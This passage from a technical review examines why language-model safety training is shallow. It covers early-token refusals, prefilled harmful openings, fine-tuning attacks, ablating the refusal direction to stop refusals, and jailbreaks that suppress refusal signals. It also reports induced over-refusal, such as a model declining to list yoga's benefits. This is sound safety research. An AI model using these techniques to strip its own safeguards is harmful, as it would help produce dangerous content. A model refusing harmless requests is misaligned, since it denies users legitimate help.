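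Adding examples to the prompt raised scores until they levelled off somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. On first questions, Llama-3.1-8B did as well with 20 to 30 examples in its prompt as it did after fine-tuning on 2,000 to 4,000 examples from the same dataset. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least for single answers, but fine-tuning was consistently better on follow-up questions. Zhao and colleagues did not test safety, so it is unclear whether URIAL's high safety scores would hold up any better on newer models than its helpfulness did.

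### Instruction following as a side effect

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that base models began following instructions after training that shouldn't teach them to. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the responses from the LIMA dataset without the instructions. An automatic judge preferred this model's answers to those of a normally instruction-tuned copy in 43 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. The base model without fine-tuning won 2.4 percent of its comparisons against the instruction-tuned copy.

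The training never showed which response belonged to which instruction, so the base model must already have been able to match them. When researchers tested this, the base model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction in 80 percent of cases, and the normally tuned model did so in 77 percent. But the base model gave even higher probabilities to text that was not a response at all.

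Training on a single narrow task worked too, though less well. A model fine-tuned only on poems won 23 percent of comparisons, and it answered ordinary questions in ordinary prose. (Chess was the exception. A model fine-tuned on chess games answered almost everything with a chess game.)

Finally, Hewitt and colleagues did no training and wrote three rules by hand. Each rule adds to or subtracts from a token's score $r(w)$, and the scores then adjust the base model's probabilities:

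$$p(w) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w)\, e^{r(w)}$$

The rules make ending the response more likely as it gets longer, penalize tokens that have already appeared, and raise or lower the scores of 15 particular tokens by the same amounts at every position. With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4 percent of comparisons.

The 15 tokens include "I", "We" and "should", which the researchers made much less likely because base models used them to "erroneously refuse to respond". The penalty for "I" is 5, which divides its odds by about 150. So Llama-2-7B refused often enough with no safety examples in its context that suppressing refusals was part of getting it to follow instructions.

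Developers increasingly include instruction data in pre-training, which complicates this whole line of work. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama-2, but they got similar results with an early version of OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included such data. A newer base model may also have been trained on many refusals by earlier chatbots, in which case the refusals it learned in pre-training come partly from those chatbots' post-training.

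### One early token can decide the response

Two models can predict the same token at nearly every position and still behave in opposite ways. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct assigns "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its replies to harmful requests. For harmless requests, its most likely first token is "Here", at only 0.26.

Suppose a user asks for dangerous instructions. The chat model writes a 40-token refusal that begins "I cannot help with that", while the base model would have begun with "Sure" and given the instructions. The base model ranks "I" tenth, so the first position is shifted, and perhaps the second. After "I cannot", however, the base model is also likely to continue with a refusal, so almost none of the later tokens are shifted. One or two shifted tokens in 40 is 2.5 to 5 percent, no more than the averages that Lin and colleagues found,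 even though the two models respond to the request in opposite ways.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studies a Llama model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using prompts that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The first sentence of its chain of thought often largely determined whether it refused. When the researchers supplied that sentence themselves, openings with similar meanings could lead to different outcomes. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a second model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

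A sharp preference for one opening word can also complicate other token-level measurements. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counts the tokens that are more likely under a Llama base model than under a chat model. The count was higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, which the paper interprets as a sign of incomplete safety training. But if a chat model puts 95 percent of its probability on "I", nearly every other token becomes less likely than it was in the base model, and the count rises even if the training worked perfectly. For the start of a response, this explanation seems at least as likely as incomplete training, because the most frequent tokens in the count were punctuation and formatting, with few openly harmful words.

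A change to very few tokens can still be hard to make. Hewitt and colleagues compare it to chess, where a weak engine might play the same move as a strong one 95 percent of the time, but working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could be very complicated. For refusal, the position to change is easy to find because it is usually the start of the response, but it may be hard to tell which requests need the change.

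How much post-training must add depends on what the base model already does. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it opens with "I", as a refusal typically does, 5 percent of the time after harmful requests and 0.05 percent of the time after harmless ones. Raising the score of "I" by 5 for every request, a rule as crude as Hewitt and colleagues' own, would increase these figures to about 89 and 7 percent. The result would be a usable but somewhat overcautious chat model, even though the rule contains no information about harm. If the base model instead opened with "I" 5 percent of the time after both kinds of request, the same rule would make it refuse 89 percent of all requests, including harmless ones, and post-training would have to supply the distinction. The token-rank measurement can't separate these two cases, because it records how the base model ranks "I" after harmful requests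 but not after harmless ones.

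## Safety training concentrated in the first tokens of a response

Lin and colleagues compared the two models mostly on harmless requests. For safety, it also matters what the models predict when a response to a harmful request is already going wrong. Qi and colleagues measured this in a paper first released in June 2024, which later researchers usually cite when they call safety training only a few tokens deep.

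### KL divergence by position

Qi and colleagues used the KL divergence, which, unlike token ranks, takes every token's probability into account. If a chat model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$, and the base model gives it $q(v)$ at the same point in the same text, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats. In an invented example, a response can only start with "I" or "Sure". The chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is $0.9 \ln 9 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{9}$, or about 1.76 nats. At a later position, the chat model splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between two tokens and the base model splits it evenly, so the divergence is $0.6 \ln 1.2 + 0.4 \ln 0.8$, or about 0.02 nats. By this measure, post-training changed the model's predictions at the first position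 almost 90 times as much as at the later one.

For the real measurement, Qi and colleagues took the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, and obtained a harmful answer to each from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They fed these answers to the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and computed the divergence at every position. In both pairs it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found the same shape for Llama-3.1-8B, with a fall from about 1.8 to about 0.5 over the first twenty tokens. (An earlier version of their paper is the source of the count of tokens that the base model favours.)

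So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the rest of it much as the base model would. But part of the fall in divergence is unrelated to safety. Lin and colleagues saw divergence shrink in ordinary responses too, and text generally becomes more predictable as it goes on, so the two models' predictions differ less. The text the models go on to write is stronger evidence than the curve, which would be fairly weak on its own.

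### Base models that start with a refusal

Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of its responses to HEx-PHI. Qi and colleagues began the two base models' responses with such openings, let the models continue, and had GPT-4 judge the results. The table gives the percentage of responses judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
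| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Without any supplied opening, the chat versions scored 0 and 2.1 percent. In the first version of their paper, Qi and colleagues wrote that "I cannot fulfill" was enough to make a base model "as safe as aligned models". That slightly overstates the result for Llama, and the published version omits the sentence. The scoring was also lenient. Responses were rated from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as harmful, so a base model could avoid that rating by rambling or giving half an answer. Still, lenient scoring can't easily explain a drop from 85 percent to 1. Refusals in ordinary text usually continue as refusals, and the base models had evidently learned this in pre-training.

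Qi and colleagues present their findings as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, and the findings are good evidence that it holds for the wording of refusals. But the researchers supplied the opening words of the refusals, and every request was harmful, so the experiment doesn't test whether a base model can tell which requests to refuse.

A chat model is much more likely to give a harmful answer once its response has begun without a refusal.

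### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues attribute this shallowness to a gap in the training data. People who write example responses have no reason to write one that starts as a bomb recipe and turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from. If this gap is the cause, adding examples that start harmfully and turn into refusals should help.

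The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal with nothing before it. The other half, the refusal abruptly followed an opening of up to 100 tokens from the harmful answer, and the model trained only on the refusal. To preserve its other behaviour, they mixed in harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier responses. They also tried limits below 100 tokens. The table shows the percentage of responses that were harmful after harmful openings of different lengths.

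| Longest bad opening in training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 47.9 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
| 25 tokens | 0.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| 50 tokens | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 14.8 |
| 100 tokens | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

The depth of the behaviour follows the depth of the training examples quite closely, but extends some way past them. Training on openings of up to 25 tokens halved the harmful responses at 160 tokens. The training had little effect on general helpfulness or mathematics. With the 100-token limit, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent, and its accuracy in school mathematics hardly changed.

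Llama-2-7B-Chat could therefore refuse deep into a response, but its original training had not taught it to. Teaching it took only 256 harmful requests, so the new behaviour is deep in Qi and colleagues' sense but superficial in the sense of needing few examples. The model had already been through Meta's safety training, which the researchers could not repeat from scratch. Recovery training helped less against an attack that disguises the request itself, reducing its success rate from 82.5 to 53.5 percent. The model may not recognize the harm in a disguised request, and practice at recovering would not fix that.

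Other changes to training extend the effect of safety training beyond the first tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training curriculum with standard preference optimization. With the curriculum, a measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. Some methods train models to keep refusing after the refusal direction is removed.

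### Limiting change at the first five tokens

The second remedy protects a chat model during later fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the first few positions, and its rate of harmful responses went from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six training steps. They therefore limited how far those positions could move. In their method, the training signal from the token $y_t$ at position $t$ has the weight

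$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-\beta_t \Delta_t}}, \qquad \Delta_t = \ln \pi_{\text{chat}}(y_t) - \ln \pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)$$

where $\pi_{\text{chat}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities under the original chat model and the model in training. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it originally was. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink sooner. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as likely as it was in the original model, its weight is 0.02 at $\beta_t = 2$ but still 0.89 at $\beta_t = 0.1$.

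After training on the harmful examples with these limits, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent without the limits. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9 and 81.6 percent. The models could still learn ordinary tasks. Llama's score for summarizing dialogues was 50.1 with the limits and 51.7 without them.

Using the weak limit at every position gave almost no protection, with a harmful rate of 86.2 percent. Using the strong limit at every position kept the model safe, but its accuracy on mathematics after fine-tuning was 2.1 percent instead of 37.4 percent. The choice of positions therefore matters. The training schedule also matters, because without a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start, the harmful rate was 29.1 percent even with the limits.

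### Why early positions get most of the training signal

Bach and colleagues propose a more general cause than missing examples. Training changes each weight in proportion to a gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the model's total error. The total error is the sum of the errors on each token of the response. They argue that the errors on early tokens produce larger gradients, because later tokens depend on longer chains of context, which dilute the signal, and because early tokens affect every prediction after them.

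Their evidence is mostly indirect. They report the falling divergence curve and the counts of tokens that the base model favours, which drop from about 45 to 35 over the response for harmful requests. They also tested penalizing these tokens while the model writes, which cut harmful responses after a four-token bad opening from 47.5 to 0.2 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A training method built on the same idea worked on four chat models, though unevenly. The rate fell from 96.1 to 16.4 percent for Qwen-3-8B, but only from 85.9 to 44.3 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B. The starting figures show that the weakness persisted in models newer than Llama 2.

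None of this evidence measures a gradient. Bach and colleagues define the gradient's size at each position but report no values for it. The token counts also fit their account poorly, because a count of what training left unfinished should be higher at late positions, and this one is lower. The argument from long chains would apply equally to pre-training, yet language models usually predict later tokens better than early ones because they have more context.

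Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a more convincing reason. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. A first token with a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, while a later one with a probability of 0.9 gets only 0.1. Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in two Llama base models, using Qi and colleagues' 256 requests. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, both in refusals and in harmful answers. The base model already predicts the rest of a refusal well once it has the first few tokens, so training on the later tokens changes it little.

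Their theorem assumes that the later probabilities are close to 1, but the measured ones levelled off at about 0.5. This gap may matter less than it seems, because the pull on a token, averaged over many examples, is the difference between its frequency in the data and the probability the model gives it. If a base model predicts the usual continuations of a refusal in about the right proportions, the pulls largely cancel, even when no single continuation is certain.

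Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position, but they did so while fine-tuning a finished chat model. The gradients were much larger at the early tokens, even with harmless data. They attribute this to the new examples leaving out stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which the chat model gave a high probability. This fits Lyu and colleagues' account, in which the gradient's size depends on how badly the model predicts a token, and position matters only because the badly predicted tokens tend to come first.

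For reinforcement learning, Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a related result. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of a response given its first $t$ tokens. The training signal from position $t$ is then

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}\left(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \ln P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing. Imagine a model that opens with "I" 90 percent of the time and then always refuses, and otherwise opens with "Sure" and always answers. The first token settles everything, so no later position gets any signal.

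Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimization. This seems too strong for real models, because all positions share the same weights, so training at one position also changes behavior at the others, and few openings fully determine the outcome. The proof still explains why recovery examples help. Young adds a penalty for failing to recover after a bad opening, and the optimal model under this penalty multiplies the odds of recovery by a constant factor, $e^{\beta}$. With $\beta = 5$, a 1 percent chance becomes about 60 percent. This is the same operation as Hewitt and colleagues' adjustment of token scores, and it works only if the base model already has some chance of recovering.

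*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* derives a similar weighting, in which a change in behaviour after an opening counts in proportion to that opening's probability. Changes after rare openings therefore count for little, and the start of a harmful answer is a rare opening for a model that nearly always refuses. The paper interprets the weighting as favouring early tokens, but the total weight is the same at every length, because the probabilities of all possible openings of a given length add up to 1. The data may also help concentrate training in the first tokens, since Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that what distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones is often concentrated in their early tokens.

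### An early decision can rest on a long computation

Before a chat model picks the first token of its response, all of its layers have processed the whole request. In Llama-2-7B, every token the user wrote passes through 32 layers. An opening "I" can therefore result from a lot of computation about what the request is for and what could go wrong. The divergence curve shows where in the response the change appears, but it doesn't measure how much computation produced it.

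The divergence also peaks in a different place if training changes where the model states its decision. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learned to write an assessment before answering. The divergence between this model and its untrained counterpart was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and faded afterwards. In an ordinary chat model, the decision appears in the first few tokens, so the divergence peaks there.

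A model that has started to answer a harmful request may still represent it as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a response and examined the activations there. A simple linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless cases more easily the further the response had gone. The activations at the response's last token gave a much weaker signal. A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, but the result makes it unlikely that chat models continue harmful answers because they have stopped representing them as harmful. They probably still do, but this has little influence on the next token, much as in the base models that wrote hateful text on instruction after declining to endorse it.

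## Removing and adding one refusal direction in thirteen chat models

The first few tokens of a response largely determine whether a chat model refuses. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched the residual streams of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, for what produces these tokens. In each model they found a single direction that they could remove to stop most refusals or add to cause them.

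The models came from five families. Qwen's and Yi's developers taught refusal through supervised fine-tuning, while the developers of Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 also used preference optimization. The result therefore doesn't depend on one company's training method.

### Computing and removing the direction

For each model, the researchers recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, near the end of the prompt and before the model had written anything. They averaged each set and subtracted:

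$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The subtraction cancels whatever is equally common in the harmful and harmless requests and leaves whatever differs systematically between them. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request and answers nearly every harmless one, what remains includes both the harmfulness of the request and the refusal the model is about to write, and the subtraction can't separate the two.

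Directional ablation then subtracts the component along $r$. For example, if $x = (3, 1, 2)$ and $r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the component is $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$. Subtracting 2.6 times $r$ leaves $x' = (1.44, -1.08, 2)$, whose component along $r$ is zero. Although the first two coordinates change a lot, the component along $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$, which is at right angles to $r$, is still 1.8. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and every token, so that no layer could restore the component and pass it to later layers.

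Activation addition adds the full difference $d$ at a single layer. Since $\mu_{\text{harmless}} + d = \mu_{\text{harmful}}$, this moves the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful requests at that layer.

### Effects on refusal

The researchers tested ablation on 100 new harmful requests. They counted typical refusal phrases and also used a separate model, Llama Guard 2, to classify each response as safe or unsafe. The second check matters because a damaged model might stop writing "I cannot" and produce gibberish instead. The models refused nearly all the requests without ablation but few with it, and Llama Guard 2 classified many of the ablated models' answers as unsafe.

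Addition had the opposite effect on harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list three benefits of yoga.

Ablation shows that these models normally need the component to refuse, and addition shows that raising it is enough to make them refuse. This is much stronger evidence than a classifier that predicts refusals from activations. In one of the Qwen models, Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes (strings of odd text that attackers append to a request) suppress the same component, so input text can change it without anyone editing the activations.

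"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" names the refusal direction for its effect on refusal. The paper says the direction might represent something like harm or danger, or might have no simple interpretation. It presents the work as a proof that such directions exist, and doesn't claim to have found the best way to extract them.

### Refusal that survives ablation

A further test complicates the idea that a single direction turns refusal on and off. The researchers gave ablated models harmful requests from HarmBench, once with no system prompt and once with each model's default system prompt. The table shows the percentage of requests that the ablated models answered.

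| Ablated model | No system prompt | Default system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 79.2 | 78.0 |

Adding a system prompt reduced the share of requests that the ablated 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered from four fifths to less than a quarter. That a paragraph of instructions could bring refusal back suggests that refusal in Llama 2 does not depend entirely on this direction. The system prompt made little difference to Qwen, and where it did, the ablated model answered more requests.

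The default prompts differ, though. Llama 2's is a long paragraph telling the model to be safe and avoid harmful content, while Qwen's says only that it is a helpful assistant. Comparing each model under its own default prompt therefore can't show by itself whether a difference in results comes from the models or the prompts.

Lin and colleagues' URIAL prompt suggests one explanation for Llama 2. The largest Llama 2 base model gave mostly safe responses when the prompt included an instruction adapted from the same system prompt, even without any example of a refusal. The ablated chat model may likewise be following the instruction in its context, through a mechanism that doesn't need the removed component.

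If so, ablation disables the default to refuse that post-training gave the model but leaves much of its ability to follow a rule about refusing. The model would still need some ability to recognize which requests the rule covers. The HarmBench scores can't confirm that it has this ability, because every request was harmful and a model that refused everything would have done even better.

### The cost to other abilities

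Ablation changed the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics by less than 1 percent on average. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, subjects on which a chat model may be close to refusing anyway.

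That explanation is plausible, but part of the loss seems to come from how they computed the direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimization to search for a direction that had the desired effects and changed answers to harmless requests as little as possible. On Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimized direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the optimized directions reduced the loss by about 40 percent. The difference in means evidently includes some components that the model uses for things other than refusal.

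### One direction or several

Wollschläger and colleagues then asked whether refusal depends on only one direction. They searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Each region is a cone, made up of all the combinations

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $N$ basis vectors at right angles to one another, leaving out the zero vector. With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The coefficients can't be negative because reversing a refusal direction would work against refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions grew.

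The directions in a cone could still all belong to one mechanism. Two directions at right angles don't affect each other within a layer, but later layers can mix them. Ablating an optimized direction at right angles to the difference in means also made the model's activations point less along the difference in means in later layers. The researchers therefore introduced a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if ablating either one leaves the other's presence unchanged at every layer.

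Several directions passed, and each stopped refusals far more often than a random direction did, though success declined with each additional direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of them together worked better than ablating the difference in means. If they had all acted on one mechanism, the later ones should have added little. The search used the same target responses for every direction, and the researchers had generated those responses with the difference in means. This may have kept them from finding even more distinct mechanisms.

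*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by comparing a model's activations before and after safety training. The change was concentrated in a few directions. The largest direction predicted refusals well, but several others at right angles to it also predicted them.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares the refusal directions for eleven categories of request, including crime, hate speech, questions that are too vague to answer, and requests for things the model can't do. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs in Gemma 2 9B scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

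Adding any of these directions has much the same effect, but this is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. At the strengths reported for Gemma, adding any one of them made the model refuse at least 92 percent of both harmful and harmless requests, which leaves little room for differences between the directions to show. Ablation shows those differences more clearly. The table gives the percentage of previously refused requests, across all categories, that each model stopped refusing.

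| Ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Unsupported requests | 0.9 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Best single category | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Mixture of all eleven | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

A direction from a mixture of requests works far better than most directions from one kind of request. A simple model gives a possible explanation. Suppose every refusal has a shared part $c$ and a part $s_i$ specific to its category, all of length one and at right angles to one another. The direction for category $i$ is then $c + s_i$, and any two of these directions have a cosine of 0.5, as in the measurements. Ablating the direction for hate speech from a request about crime removes only half of the shared part. The average of all eleven directions is $c$ plus one eleventh of each specific part, and ablating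 it removes the shared part completely for every category.

Real activations are more complicated than this model, and the results for Gemma are not fully consistent. The paper also reports that ablating the safety direction made refusals collapse in the safety categories, which is hard to reconcile with a change of only 1.8 percent across the whole pool. Still, the model explains how eleven distinct directions can coexist with one very effective direction. It may also explain some of Arditi and colleagues' success, since they drew their harmful requests from several datasets.

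The differences between categories may partly reflect wording and subject matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for these with 213 sets of closely matched requests. A model might have to refuse a request for someone's phone number because the person doesn't exist, or because the person is real and the number is private. Each set pairs both kinds of request with similar ones that the model should answer.

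Across six models, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Three of the six were versions that the researchers had trained further on both kinds of refusal. A classifier trained on safety refusals classified 80 to 86 percent of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63 percent of the safety cases correctly, not far above chance. Son and colleagues concluded that the model computes the decision to refuse first and the reason for it in later layers.

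For the superficial alignment hypothesis, what the refusal directions represent matters more than whether there are one or five. The number makes little difference because even five directions are a tiny part of the residual stream, which has 5,120 dimensions in Qwen 2.5 14B.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that the refusal direction represents only the decision to decline a request, not the request's harmfulness. If so, a model could lose the direction and still tell dangerous requests from safe ones, which it could not do if the direction represented harmfulness.

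They compared two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. The whole prompt ends with fixed markers that a chat template adds to show that the user has finished. Removing those markers made chat models refuse harmful requests much less often, which suggested that refusal partly forms while the model processes them.

To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, the researchers used harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the end of the user's request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. A harmful request that the model would answer therefore grouped with other harmful requests at the first position and with other accepted requests at the second.

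This gave them two directions, one from each position. Adding either to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so refusal rates can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

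The first result is convincing because the model answered yes when a push toward refusing would have favoured no. The second is weaker because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word the researchers counted as refusal-like. The refusal direction may have left the model's judgement unchanged, or it may only have made "No" more likely. Either way, the test is evidence that the direction doesn't mainly represent harmfulness.

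Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal in a Qwen2 model to detect dangerous requests disguised by persuasive language. This method caught 75 percent of them, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a model built for this task. The harmfulness signal was also robust to fine-tuning that taught a model to accept harmful requests.

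So a model can lose much of its tendency to refuse while keeping much of its ability to recognize harm. The same distinction appeared repeatedly in the training experiments, where a base model's knowledge of what is harmful had little influence on what it wrote. The researchers mention the superficial alignment hypothesis and ask whether safety training teaches mostly surface refusals or a deeper understanding of harm. They studied only chat models, so their results can't show which stage of training produced the refusal signal or the harm signal.

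The harmfulness and refusal signals overlap a good deal by the end of the prompt. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared two directions at the position just before the response. One was the usual difference between harmful and harmless requests, and the other was the difference between harmful requests that the model refused and those it answered. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 in five models, as one would expect if the model has by then used the harmfulness signal to produce the refusal signal.

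### Models in which ablation raises refusal

Gupta and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models that refuse in conversation also refrain from harmful actions. They also tried to repeat the ablation experiment, but only partly succeeded. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused before and after ablation. The last column shows how much ablation changed the model's next-token predictions on harmless requests, measured by KL divergence. Arditi and colleagues accepted only directions for which this divergence was below 0.1.

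| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 68 | 33 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 49 | 33 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71 | 59 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78 | 94 | 1.59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66 | 100 | 11.34 |

Ablating the refusal direction made refusal more common in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Removing a random direction changed the refusal rate by at most two percentage points in any of the five models, so the increase wasn't a general effect of disturbing the activations.

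The last column, however, suggests that the failures are due more to the directions than to the models. Only Command R's direction met Arditi and colleagues' standard, and ablating it cut refusals in half. The researchers had picked the layer where the two averages were furthest apart, which was more than four fifths of the way through every model. A direction from such a late layer may have more to do with particular words than with the decision to refuse.

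Ablating the plain difference in means produced broken text in Gemma. The 100 percent figure comes from a modified version, in which the researchers first removed whatever the direction had in common with the model's average activation. To illustrate the problem with the plain version, suppose harmless requests average 500 along a direction and harmful ones 510. Ablation sets both to zero, far outside the model's normal range, although lowering the harmful ones by 10 would have made them look harmless.

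These results limit the original finding but don't refute it. Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 had other candidate layers with acceptable side effects, but Mistral and Gemma had none in the range that Gupta and colleagues searched. Wollschläger and colleagues found a similar problem in the Qwen 2.5 models, where most difference-in-means directions had side effects that were too large. A clean direction of this kind seems to be common in chat models, but the simple method doesn't always find one.

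In the experiments with tools, the researchers gave the models functions for tasks such as placing trades or retrieving patient records, and made harmful requests that involved using them. Qwen3 made unsafe calls for 52 percent of the requests it had refused in plain conversation. In four of the five models, the component along the refusal direction was lower when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in conversation prevented only 24 percent of Qwen3's unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Of the calls it still made, 89 percent were unsafe. In this setting, the component mostly influenced whether the model called a tool and had little effect on whether the call was safe.

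Multiple-choice questions also weaken the signal. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, used questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Llama 3.1 8B often refused these as open questions, but it almost never refused when it had to choose from four lettered answers. For the questions it usually refused, the cosine between the activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open form and about 0.035 in the multiple-choice form. Ordinary harmless prompts scored about 0.03. (The same pattern in Qwen3 8B was much weaker.)

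The question's content was the same in both forms, so the direction must partly reflect the kind of reply the model is about to give. That fits Zhao and colleagues' view that it signals refusal more than harm.

### The refusal direction and the first tokens

The early-token effect and the refusal direction are both cited as evidence that safety training is shallow, but they are different measurements. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that a base model and its chat version give to successive tokens of a response, so the early-token effect describes where in the text the two models differ. Arditi and colleagues worked inside a single chat model. They computed the refusal direction before the response began, then ablated it throughout the prompt and the response. Their result describes which part of the activations that model uses, and it could hold at any position in the text. Neither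 measurement tests whether the base model already has that direction.

The measurements do overlap at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of the response. If a component along the refusal direction makes "I" the most likely opening, and the opening largely determines what follows, then both effects would have the same cause. Arditi and colleagues relied on part of this connection when they used the probability of typical opening words such as "I" as a quick measure of refusal.

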